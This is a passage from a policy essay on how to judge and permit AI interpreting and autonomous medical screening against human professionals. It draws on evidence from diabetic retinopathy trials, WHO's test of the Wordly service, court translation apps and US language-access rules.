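A developer can get better data without replacing anyone. When interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles correct AI drafts of discharge summaries, they produce a corrected version of every error they catch, which is the data a developer needs. For live speech, software could translate silently while a human interpreter speaks, and the developer could compare the two translations. This costs more than substitution because the hospital still pays the interpreter, but it avoids putting current patients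 at risk to build a better system for future ones. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call that trade ethically controversial. They add that using the same computer driver in every vehicle spreads mistakes as efficiently as lessons, because a faulty update can cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdraws it.

### Cheap service for people who now get none

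Human interpreting is expensive, which limits how much of it people get. Wisconsin's county courts spent more than $3.7 million on it in 2023, according to GovTech. Dane County hired over 90 interpreters in 2024, some from across the country, and its bill was more than $408,000, up from about $171,000 in 2014. Software needs no travel or booking, so organisations can offer it in conversations where they would never have paid for an interpreter.

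Claudio Fantinuoli, who teaches at the University of Mainz and used to be chief technology officer of an interpreting company, calls the likely result "AI-first" interpreting. In *AI-First Interpreting Approach* (2025), an article for the language-industry association GALA, he describes a market in which people use software by default and call in a human when it falls short, much as travellers now book online and go to an agent for a complicated trip. He expects AI interpreting to be virtually indistinguishable from human interpreting by 2030. So far, he says, demand has come mostly from settings that interpreters never served. Police and hospitals already use Google Translate when they have nothing else.

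Fantinuoli forecasts this shift more than he recommends it. He warns that software may lack the mediating skills that medical consultations and asylum hearings need, that it will perform poorly in languages with little training data, and that institutions will be tempted to use it indiscriminately. His warnings carry some weight because he holds patents in speech translation and has little professional reason to play down the technology.

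The cost argument is strongest for people who would otherwise have no professional to help them. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told GovTech that AI was clearly an improvement on having no translator, but he worried about using it to replace existing ones. To extend the invented example, suppose critical conversations lead to harm 20 times per 1,000 with no interpreter, 10 with AI and 5 with a professional. If no interpreter turns up for a share *m* of these conversations, the present service leads to 5(1 − *m*) + 20*m* harms per 1,000. Using AI for all of them leads to fewer harms once *m* exceeds a third.

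But a hospital could keep its interpreters and use software only to fill the gaps. If interpreters can't cover a third of conversations, that policy causes about 6.7 harms per 1,000 conversations, compared with 10 if AI handles them all. The cost argument is therefore a stronger reason to add AI to an inadequate service than to dismiss its interpreters. To justify dismissing them, a hospital would need to show that it spends the savings on something that prevents more harm than the interpreters did.

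### When the average is good and some people lose

Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, who doesn't know who they will be, real patients know which language they speak. Koopman and Widen quote a case from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which self-driving vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the additional deaths are among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the vehicles. Koopman and Widen also imagine that road deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Most people would find that intolerable, but whether it wrongs the children depends on how many died at school buses before, which the example omits. If fewer die there now, children have gained along with everyone else.

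A good average can also turn bad when the mix of cases changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the invented hospital, with 9,000 routine encounters a year and 1,000 critical ones, moves 5,000 of the routine bookings to a website in the patients' own languages. The software would then prevent four harms in the remaining 4,000 routine encounters and still add five in the 1,000 critical ones. Because it would cause one more harm than it prevents, it would fail the test it passed a year earlier, when the hospital approved it. Results also vary by place in driving. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco.

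The comparison itself can also mislead, through what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". New vehicles with automatic emergency braking might have 10% fewer deaths than the older national fleet even if the computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car, because the braking more than makes up for the difference. Similarly, a hospital that replaced a crackling telephone line with AI interpreting on new tablets with good microphones might credit the software with improvements that came from the microphones.

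The public may reject a system even if it outperforms professionals on average. Research cited by Koopman and Widen found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals, people protested and a San Francisco supervisor urged California to let residents vote on whether the cars could operate. Defenders of average use have to account for such reactions, even if they think them irrational. If early release provokes a ban, the loss of the people the system would have saved during the ban must be weighed against the benefits of releasing it early.

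One reply to the complaint that some people lose is to compensate them. If a system does more good than harm, those who gain from it can afford to pay those who lose. The United States does something similar for certain vaccines, taxing each dose to fund payments to people they injure. But the payment has to actually be made, since it doesn't help an injured pedestrian that the winners could pay. Money also can't replace a life, and a patient who never finds out that an AI interpreter mistranslated something will never make a claim.

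The other reply is that everyone would have agreed to the system beforehand, when each person expected to benefit. This reply, like Frick's defence of judging complaints by people's prospects, applies to a Spanish speaker who might need either directions or surgery, but not to a Somali speaker who does worse at every visit.

### Adding a group floor

Many defenders of average use would therefore add a rule that no group may end up worse off. A 2020 report for the European Commission on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, which Koopman and Widen discuss, recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. The British draft safety principles contain a similar rule.

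The floor determines whether the system is permitted, and the average only helps to choose among the policies that pass. To see why, let *p* be each group's share of use, *h* its rate of harm without the system and *a* its rate with it. The average-use standard requires the sum of *p* × *a* across all groups to be lower than the sum of *p* × *h*. The floor requires *a* to be no higher than *h* in every group. If the floor is met and at least one group does better, the average must improve too.

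A floor also gives some protection when the mix of use changes. If no group does worse with the system than without it, no shift in use from one group to another can make total harm higher than it would have been without the system. Shifts within a group can still raise harm above that level. If the hospital defines its groups by language, it could meet the floor for Spanish speakers this year and break it next year if more of their conversations are critical.

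The outcome therefore depends heavily on how finely people are grouped. If everyone is in one group, the floor adds nothing beyond the average. If each person is a separate group, almost no change can pass, because nearly every new system harms someone the old one would have spared. If patients in critical conversations count as a group, the invented hospital's software fails the floor for that group, and the hospital ends up with the split policy.

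Even then, the floor differs from the hardest-setting standard because it requires only that people be no worse off than they would have been otherwise. Imperfect software therefore passes for a patient who would have had no interpreter, whereas the hardest-setting standard requires the software to be good enough even when there is no alternative. Failing the floor also has narrower consequences, since a hospital whose software serves Somali speakers badly can keep human translators for them and use AI for Spanish.

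A city can't separate people so easily, because pedestrians and passengers share the streets. If engineers couldn't protect the pedestrians in Goodall's example, the floor would keep the vehicles off the road and 900 more people would die. An absolute floor lets a small loss to one group block any gain to the rest, a problem Harsanyi would have recognised. Defenders of the floor can avoid this by letting large gains override small losses, but then they have to say how many passengers' lives saved would justify the death of one more pedestrian.

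## The case for a separate permission for each setting

A hospital that can only switch its AI interpreter on or off for the whole building has to choose between the needs of its surgical patients and those of its front desk. The hardest-setting and average-use standards lead to different choices. Defenders of separate permissions say this conflict arises only when one permission must cover every setting. With a permission for each setting, the invented hospital could adopt the split policy, which causes less harm than switching the interpreter on or off everywhere.

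Several existing regimes attach conditions to automation in this way, including the US rule on health translation, Wisconsin's rules on dispensing medicines, Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals and British law on self-driving vehicles. For a divided permission to work, it needs five parts:

1. A boundary that staff can state in advance and someone else can check afterwards. "Routine conversations" is too vague, but "telephone calls in Spanish to book or move an outpatient appointment" would do.
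2. A test inside that boundary, with the kinds of patients, staff and equipment that the permission covers.
3. A way for the system to recognise that a case is outside the boundary and hand it to a person who is available to take it.
4. Monitoring, to find out whether the system still performs as it did in the test and whether people keep to the boundary.
5. A rule for widening the boundary, so that a new setting requires new evidence.

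*The robotic PIANO*, a surgeons' review of robotic surgery, similarly recommends that every automated function have a declared operating domain, handover plan and accountable supervisor.

### An eye examination without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes were having eye examinations as often as doctors recommended, so many would otherwise have had no examination at all.

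The FDA authorises a device for specific "indications", meaning the patients and condition it is for. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. It warns clinics not to use the software to look for glaucoma or any other disease. An inspector could check most of this from a clinic's records.

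Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software in ten primary care clinics. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers graded these without seeing the software's output. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm prevented it from accessing the software or the results until the trial ended.

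Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had results that the researchers could analyse in full. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%. Both figures exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

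An almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a set of laboratory images. In the clinic trial, the software was checked against more detailed images, so the novice photographers account for only part of the drop. Even so, a clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed 13% in the trial.

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, persistent vision loss or earlier retinal surgery, who need a specialist anyway. It also excluded anyone who could not understand the study or sign a consent form. The permission covers an adult with diabetes and dementia, although the trial tested no such patients. They might find it harder to keep still for the camera.

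The analysis excluded another 73 people who completed the procedures, 40 because they had no completed grading from the expert readers and 33 because the software gave no result. Nearly half of the 73 had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of those in the analysis. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a gap of that size would seldom arise by chance in groups this large. A passing result in one setting can hide poor performance for a particular group, just as an average across settings can, unless someone also checks the results for each group.

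### Handing over, monitoring and widening

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph and prompts staff to retake any it can't read. After three failed attempts, staff widen the patient's pupils with drops and try up to three more times. The software never obtained a readable set of images for 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. Under the label, clinics should retest or refer such patients immediately. If clinics refer them all, 183 of the 208 participants with the disease (88%) reach a specialist, compared with 173 (83%) if clinics send them home, which is below the trial's target.

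The software can recognise a bad photograph, but it doesn't reliably recognise diseases other than the one it screens for. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and it flagged only five of them. AI interpreting has a similar problem, because a mistranslated idiom doesn't have an obvious defect that software can detect, as a blurred photograph does.

Monitoring is the weakest of the five parts in the 2018 permission. The FDA's special conditions cover testing, training, labelling and software changes, but none requires the maker to keep measuring accuracy in ordinary clinics. The agency relied partly on later examinations, which may find what earlier ones missed because retinopathy progresses slowly, but this protects only patients who come back.

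Most devices have far less evidence behind them. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a census of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from enrolment. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

The permitted uses of AI eye screening have expanded mostly through new tests. EyeArt, the second system, began with two Canon cameras, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*. In 2023 the FDA also cleared it for a Topcon camera after a new study at several centres, as reported in Healio's *FDA clears use of Topcon retinal camera with EyeArt AI system* (2023). The FDA cleared a third system, AEYE-DS, in 2022 after a study of 531 people. Its maker then ran two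 large prospective studies to support use with a handheld camera, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. In July 2026 the agency cleared another system, iPredict-DR, as its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows. All four systems screen adults for diabetic retinopathy.

The 2018 permission did not cover children and teenagers with diabetes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young patients who completed screening to 100%. That suggests the exclusion may leave some of them unscreened, but a completed examination can still give a wrong result. Abràmoff and colleagues suspected that the more reflective retinas of younger people caused some of the software's false alarms, so a permission for children would need its own accuracy test.

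A permission can also widen through comparison with earlier devices. Once the FDA has authorised a new type of device, later makers can usually get theirs authorised by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI authorisations up to June 2026, 96% of which took this route. He cites earlier research that traced many of them, through chains of comparison, back to devices with no AI at all. The difference at each step may be small, but over a long chain these differences can add up to a device very unlike anything the agency first tested.

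### Europe's classification by purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company may therefore have few legal duties when it sells a language model for writing advertisements, but many when it sells the same model for ranking job applicants.

The Act treats as high-risk both a list of stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI built into products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The list doesn't include interpreting in its own right. The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may not count as high-risk.

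The Act also gives an organisation the provider's duties if it puts a system to a high-risk use the provider didn't intend, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A hospital that repurposed a booking assistant to sort emergency patients by urgency would have to justify the new use itself.

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines and published only one standard by then. Europe has therefore decided which uses count as high-risk before settling how to test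 systems for them, and nobody can yet know how well these categories will work.

### When a routine call becomes an emergency

Staff often don't know the stakes when an encounter begins. A patient may ring to move an appointment and then mention chest pain.

Suppose half of the invented hospital's critical encounters start as routine ones, with the software interpreting. To stay below the 18% limit that applies when critical harms have a weight of ten, the software would have to hand over at least 64% of the conversations that turn critical, early enough for a human interpreter to help. That is a demanding requirement, but the hospital can measure the handover rate with scripted calls that turn critical partway through.

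A permission can also define its setting by facts that staff know at the start. Eye clinics know a patient's age, diagnosis and symptoms before anyone takes a photograph. A hospital knows when someone has called the booking line, but it doesn't know in advance whether a visit to the doctor will stay routine. If nothing known at the start predicts which visits will turn critical, all of them belong in the critical setting. Lopez Vera's patient with chest tightness would then have had a human interpreter throughout, and the software would have been used much less.

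### Pressure to move the boundary

Every boundary gives software vendors something to lobby about. When the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, it removed machinery from the Act's direct application and left the European Commission to add AI requirements under machinery law, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The wider aim of avoiding duplicate duties was reasonable, but it has no bearing on how safely any machine performs. A provider can also try to stay out of the high-risk class by describing its product's purpose modestly.

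The other standards also invite lobbying, over which setting counts as hardest or which harms go into the average. Separate permissions create more boundaries to lobby over, although less depends on each one. Regulators can limit the damage by publishing the test for a wider permission before anyone applies for it.

Users also extend approvals to new uses without asking permission. American doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug "off-label", for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of it had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues (2016), who followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec, found more adverse reactions when doctors prescribed off-label without strong evidence. Off-label use with strong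 evidence was about as safe as approved use.

These rates should worry defenders of separate permissions. At the invented hospital, the same 18% limit is reached once about 2% of the software's conversations are critical ones it should not be handling. At a weight of three, the figure is about 6%, and both figures are far below 21%.

Software is easier to confine to approved uses than a pill, which works the same way whoever takes it. A hospital can install an AI interpreter only on the booking line, lock it to the languages it has passed in, and keep a log for an auditor. Doctors can also legally prescribe drugs off-label, but a hospital need not give its staff the same freedom with an interpreting tool. These controls are a reason to expect less drift into unapproved uses than with drugs, but the hospital would still have to measure it.

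### A machine for the poor

Separate permissions could also mean that richer patients see professionals while poorer ones get AI. Clinics that can't afford specialists have the most reason to buy software, and may buy a cheaper version. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view of the retina.

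The machine isn't always the worse option, though. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. Many poorer patients had no examination before, and *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that diabetic vision loss is more common where specialists are scarce. IDx-DR also refers patients who test positive to a human specialist, which helps only if they can get an appointment and afford it.

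The objection is stronger when a permission applies only if no professional is available. A hospital that may use AI whenever it has no interpreter can save money by employing fewer interpreters. To prevent this, a regulator could allow the software only if the hospital maintains its interpreting service, and apply the same pass mark in rich and poor districts.

### What would show that the position fails

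The case for separate permissions fails if permissions don't stay limited to their settings in practice. Audits might keep finding more use outside the permitted setting than the hospital can tolerate, even after it has trained staff and locked the software to particular phones. Or regulators might keep widening permissions without new tests. In either case, one permission would effectively cover every setting, and the hospital would again have to judge the software by either its hardest setting or its average use.

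Generative AI may be especially hard to keep within boundaries because it can respond to almost any request. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking how it should evaluate such products. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper cites two studies that call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. Those studies propose an approach closer to a doctor's training, with examinations, supervised practice and regular reassessment.

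The approach the FDA describes would test the finished product as users will encounter it, so permission could be limited to particular uses. A company could build an appointment interpreter on a general model and seek permission for that product alone. The FDA's paper also raises the possibility of stricter controls on products that patients use themselves, because patients are less able than clinicians to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has not adopted any of this as policy. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

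## Whether a professional would have been there: interpreting

A rule that lets a hospital use AI only when no interpreter is available could cover very few conversations or most of them, depending on who interprets now. This affects the other standards too, because the invented hospital's figures for human interpreting assumed that an interpreter always turned up, and real hospitals and courts often do without one.

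### Who interprets now

Over 25 million people in the United States have limited English, according to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a legal guide from the National Health Law Program (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025). Almost every hospital, clinic and insurer they deal with must offer them a free, qualified interpreter.

Many patients with limited English don't get a professional interpreter. Schenker and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns of Interpreter Use for Hospitalized Patients with Limited English Proficiency*, surveyed 234 Spanish- and Chinese-speaking patients in hospital. When they first saw a doctor, 17% had a professional interpreter and 28% relied on a relative, a friend or another patient. Another 14% got by without an interpreter or hardly spoke with the doctor. Most of the others had a doctor who knew their language or a staff member who interpreted. With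 nurses, 4% had a professional interpreter, and 38% got by without an interpreter or hardly spoke with the nurse.

The survey is 15 years old, and hospitals now use telephone and video interpreting much more, so today's figures are probably better. But the difference between doctors and nurses may well remain, because few hospitals book an interpreter each time a nurse asks about pain. Professionals were most often absent from short, frequent conversations, which are also the ones that software handles best. Some of those conversations are about medicines, though, where a mistake can be serious.

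Courts have a similar gap. California must provide interpreters in criminal and juvenile cases and in some civil ones. In other civil cases, its courts provide them as funding allows, according to the Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025). In 2015, only 9 of the state's 58 county courts offered interpreters in the most pressing civil disputes, such as evictions and child custody. That number rose to 47 by the end of 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With 220 languages spoken in California, courts face an interpreter shortage* (2017), and to 51 by early 2019, according to CalMatters' *How to ensure equal access to the law* (2019). Even a court that offers interpreters may not have one available on the day one is needed.

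The evidence on shortages is less clear. The 2025 study found that courts generally met the need for Spanish interpreters and that the lasting shortages were in other languages. But a survey in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) found that 30 of the 31 courts that were recruiting had a Spanish vacancy. Both can be true because contractors cover much of the work. Between the 2021–22 and 2024–25 financial years, the number of interpreters the courts employed fell from 799 to 673, while the number of contractors rose from 1,035 to 1,193.

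The same survey found fewer than ten complaints about language access statewide. Two weeks after the council discussed it, a group of legal aid organisations sent the council a long list of failures, published as California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026). In a Los Angeles eviction case, the judge refused to wait for a Spanish interpreter, and the tenant learned what had happened only after the hearing ended. In another, the court asked a Cantonese-speaking tenant's lawyer to interpret, although they shared no language. On its website, San Benito County tells people who need an interpreter at its self-help centre to bring their own.

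Advocates chose these incidents, so they don't show how common such failures are. But they do suggest that a low number of complaints is poor evidence that interpreters were present. California's records of interpreter use don't show how common the failures are either, because they count only the events that somebody interpreted. Slator's *New Report Exposes Language Access Failures in Massachusetts Court System* describes a survey of lawyers and advocates in the state, in which 62% reported postponements for lack of an interpreter and 36% said that cases had gone ahead without one. Those are shares of respondents, and the share of hearings affected could be much lower.

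### Errors by professionals, relatives and nobody

If no professional comes, a relative or a bilingual receptionist may interpret, or the doctor may try a few words of Spanish. *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores et al., 2012) compared these arrangements with professional interpreting, using recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted at 20 visits, untrained people interpreted at 27, and 10 had no interpreter. The researchers found 1,884 errors and judged which could have affected the child's care.

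| Who interpreted | Share of errors that could have affected care |
|---|---|
| Professional with at least 100 hours of training | 2% |
| All professionals | 12% |
| Untrained person | 22% |
| Nobody | 20% |

On this measure, an untrained interpreter was no better than having no interpreter. Among the professionals, years of experience did not matter much, but those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less. A hospital that compares software with "a professional" therefore needs to say how much training that person has had.

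The percentages are shares of the errors and don't give the number of harmful errors per visit. They also come from a small sample in one language.

Nápoles and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters of Spanish-speaking Latinos*, found that untrained interpreters made errors in 54% of the short passages they handled, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals working by video. The video result matters because a hospital with no professional interpreter in the building can often reach one by video, and it should try that before counting an interpreter as unavailable.

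### The World Health Organization's test of Wordly

Some departments of the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to keep their meetings multilingual but couldn't afford interpreters, so they asked WHO's interpreting team whether AI would be good enough. The team tested a commercial service called Wordly and described the results in WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, which is undated but refers to staff guidance from 2025.

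The team took 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of WHO's six official languages. It chose speeches with difficulties such as strong accents, figures, acronyms and cultural references. Half were very fast. The team considers 100 to 115 words a minute ideal, and Spain's delegate spoke at 185.

Wordly interpreted each speech into the other five languages, which made 90 interpretations. For 12 speeches the testers specified the language in advance, and for the other six Wordly had to detect it as speakers changed. Graders divided each interpretation into segments of a sentence or two and scored each segment 1, 0.5 or 0, mainly for content. The pass mark was 75%. The graders also noted every "reputational risk", meaning an error that could expose a speaker to ridicule, damage WHO or a country, or cause diplomatic trouble. An interpretation with even one such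 error failed.

Scores ranged from 5% to 83%, with an average of 46%. Only one interpretation, of Australia's speech into French, reached the pass mark. Every interpretation, including that one, contained at least one reputational risk, and none passed under the team's full rule. The team counted 228 such risks in total, or about two and a half per interpretation.

The exact pass mark made little difference, since only five more interpretations would have passed on content if it had been 70%. Wordly averaged 48% when it was given the language and 40% when it had to identify it, so language identification wasn't the main problem either.

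Some of the errors were absurd, such as Brunei Darussalam becoming "the brunette Russel" in Arabic. Others were easier to miss but would matter just as much in a hospital. One speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen by about 70%, which became a fall to about 70% in the French and Russian versions. Wordly also lagged by more than 32 seconds at times, while a human usually lags by five seconds or less, and it sometimes lost the end of a speech.

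WHO allows AI interpreting in internal staff meetings but not in meetings with outsiders. The team recommended that someone who understands the languages attend the internal meetings, and that organisers send in recordings for monitoring. The team had not tested the service in an internal meeting, so the permission rests on a judgement that mistakes matter less among colleagues.

Nobody graded human interpreters on the same scale. The report describes what a human would probably have done with a difficult passage, such as using a president's title instead of an unfamiliar name. These accounts are the expert opinion of the graders, most of whom were WHO interpreters and translators and knew they were marking a machine. A human would very probably have scored well above 46%. But human interpreters also drop details when a delegate reads at 185 words a minute, and we can't tell whether they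 would have reached 75% on every speech or avoided every reputational risk.

The test is strong evidence that this service, at that time, was unfit for ministers' speeches. KUDO, a rival, did about as badly when another international organisation tested it. The scores don't apply to slower and simpler speech, or to newer systems. They also don't answer the departments' own question. A meeting with no money for interpreters would otherwise have had no interpreting, and the team did not measure whether delegates understood more with Wordly than with nothing. A delegate might find even half of a speech useful. WHO had another reason to refuse, because a bad error would embarrass WHO and the speaker's country as well as the listener.

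### Tests with people on the same scale

Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) compared AI services with human interpreters in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*. In June 2025 they held a live event at the University of Warsaw, with an introduction in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English on Japan, and questions from the audience. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two final-year students and two commercial AI services interpreted the event at the same time. Two evaluators counted the errors in three samples totalling 2,073 words of the original speech.

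| Interpreter | Errors | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited professionals | 11 | 5 |
| Students | 27 | 13 |
| AI service 1 | 53 | 26 |
| AI service 2 | 51 | 25 |

The AI services made almost five times as many errors as the professionals and nearly twice as many as the students. The services had particular trouble with ordinary untidy speech. When the lecturer began a quotation with "America is...", apologised and started again, one service's Polish translation said that America was sorry. The professionals left out the false start.

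This was one event in one pair of languages, and a wrong article counted as much as a reversed meaning. The students had also completed three semesters of training in simultaneous interpreting, which makes them a demanding comparison for an AI that would replace a patient's cousin.

By contrast, the AI made fewer errors than the human (28 against 49) in a recent study by Ioannidis of interpreting from English into Greek in the European Parliament, summarised in *The Loop We Didn't Choose* (Vlachopoulos, 2026). Most of the human's errors were omissions, which shortened the speech but left it coherent. The AI left nothing out, and its errors were mistranslations, wrong terms and remarks in the wrong tone. An organisation that worries about false statements might not choose the AI, even though it made fewer errors.

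Listeners' comprehension may be a better measure than either count. Vlachopoulos also describes an experiment by Matsushita with 56 journalists at a press conference in Japan on climate policy. Those who heard a human interpreter averaged 4.5 out of 10 on a comprehension test, and those who heard AI averaged 3.7. The gap is much smaller than the Warsaw error counts would suggest. A third group with no interpreting would have shown how much the AI contributed to the 3.7.

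Written instructions are easier for software, because it doesn't have to recognise speech. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Khoong and colleagues (2019) found that Google Translate translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. By 2025, in the trial of discharge instructions described earlier, AI had matched professional translators in Spanish.

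The results are far worse for languages with less data. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021) found that the software kept the meaning of 94% of instructions in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. The 2025 trial found the same pattern in Somali. Newer models may not have improved equally in every language.

Professional interpreters are scarcest in the less common languages, which are largely the languages in which software makes the most errors. This weakens the case for using AI wherever professionals are missing. A Spanish speaker is more likely to be offered good software, but is also more likely to have a human interpreter available.

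### What the rules assume about the alternative

The American health rule treats the absence of a professional as a temporary problem. As of 20 July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required health providers to offer a qualified interpreter and to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text. A hospital may not require patients to bring their own interpreter. In an emergency, it may rely on an untrained adult accompanying the patient while it looks for a professional, who must then confirm or add to what the adult interpreted. Outside an emergency, it may rely on that adult only if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present. A child may interpret only in an emergency.

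The HHS Office for Civil Rights takes a similar view of machine translation. Its 2024 letter gives the example of an ambulance crew with no other way to talk to a patient. The crew may reasonably use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable.

Lawyers disagree about whether the review requirement covers speech. The letter defines machine translation as text-based, while Youdelman and de Kervor include speech. On their reading, a human would have to review AI interpreting whenever accuracy was essential, which is hardly possible in a live conversation. On either reading, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter wherever the law requires interpreting, though patients may decline.

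In practice, the rule compares AI with a professional who ought to be there. This protects patients from a hospital that would rather buy software than pay interpreters, but it doesn't make an interpreter available at three in the morning or pay for one. Youdelman and de Kervor report that Medicare and most private insurers don't reimburse language services, and that only 18 states reimburse them through Medicaid's standard payments to providers and the related children's programme.

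Court guidance has also been cautious. In 2025 the National Center for State Courts published *Machine Translation: Considerations and Cautions for Courts*, which California Rural Legal Assistance describes as calling for safeguards. The center also surveyed courts about California's translation app. In June 2025 it reported that courts should not use the app for complex interactions and that there was little national guidance on such tools.

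That app shows what can happen when nobody else would have been there to interpret. At least 32 county courts used it at various times from about 2020, at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres. Courts were supposed to use it only for short, simple exchanges when no other language help was reasonably available. The California Courts closed it on 24 April 2026. Legal aid groups had obtained transcripts through public records requests, and they published examples that August. In one, a clerk's advice about asking a judge to reduce a fine came out as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever".

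The person at the counter would at least have known that something was wrong with that sentence. In a more dangerous exchange, a Punjabi speaker said they did not have much money, and the app told the clerk the opposite. Without an interpreter or an app, both would have known that they didn't understand each other, and the clerk might have phoned for help or asked the person to come back. A fluent mistranslation hides the misunderstanding. AI can therefore be worse than having no interpreter in some conversations, even if it is better on average.

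The groups chose which errors to include, so their letter gives no error rate. They ask that a qualified human review every machine translation before it reaches a court user. That is practical for a leaflet, but at a counter, anyone able to review each sentence in time could interpret instead, so the request amounts to a ban on AI for live speech. Such a ban also wouldn't have helped the domestic violence survivor in Yuba County who spoke Dari. Staff there gave her the forms for a restraining order in English and told her to use Google Translate.

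The app had already closed when the groups wrote. They wanted to stop the courts from adopting a successor without better checks.

Wisconsin legislators came close to allowing AI interpreting even where a professional was available. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 377* would have let any state or local body give people AI tools in place of an interpreter, including where the law required it to appoint one. The Assembly passed the bill by 51 votes to 45 in January 2026 and a Senate committee recommended it by 3 to 2, according to LegiScan's *WI AB377*. It lapsed on 23 March 2026 without a vote of the full Senate. A narrower bill, on AI interpreting in court proceedings, died in committee the same day, according to the record of the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025).

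Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting* reports that the bill's lead sponsor, David Murphy, argued that courts sometimes had to fly interpreters in from other states. Those litigants had an interpreter, though an expensive one, so AI can't be defended in their cases as better than nobody. Cost may still be a good argument for AI, but its supporters have to show that the savings are worth the extra errors. The bill had no test for when an AI tool was good enough, and one committee member thought the bill would also cover the state university's hospital.

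### How often a professional has to be missing

In the earlier version of the invented example, AI in every critical conversation did better than the present service once professionals missed a third of them. That assumed 20 harms per 1,000 conversations with nobody to interpret, 10 with AI and 5 with a professional. If the first figure is 30 instead, and a professional is missing from a share *m* of conversations, the present service causes

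5(1 − *m*) + 30*m* = 5 + 25*m*

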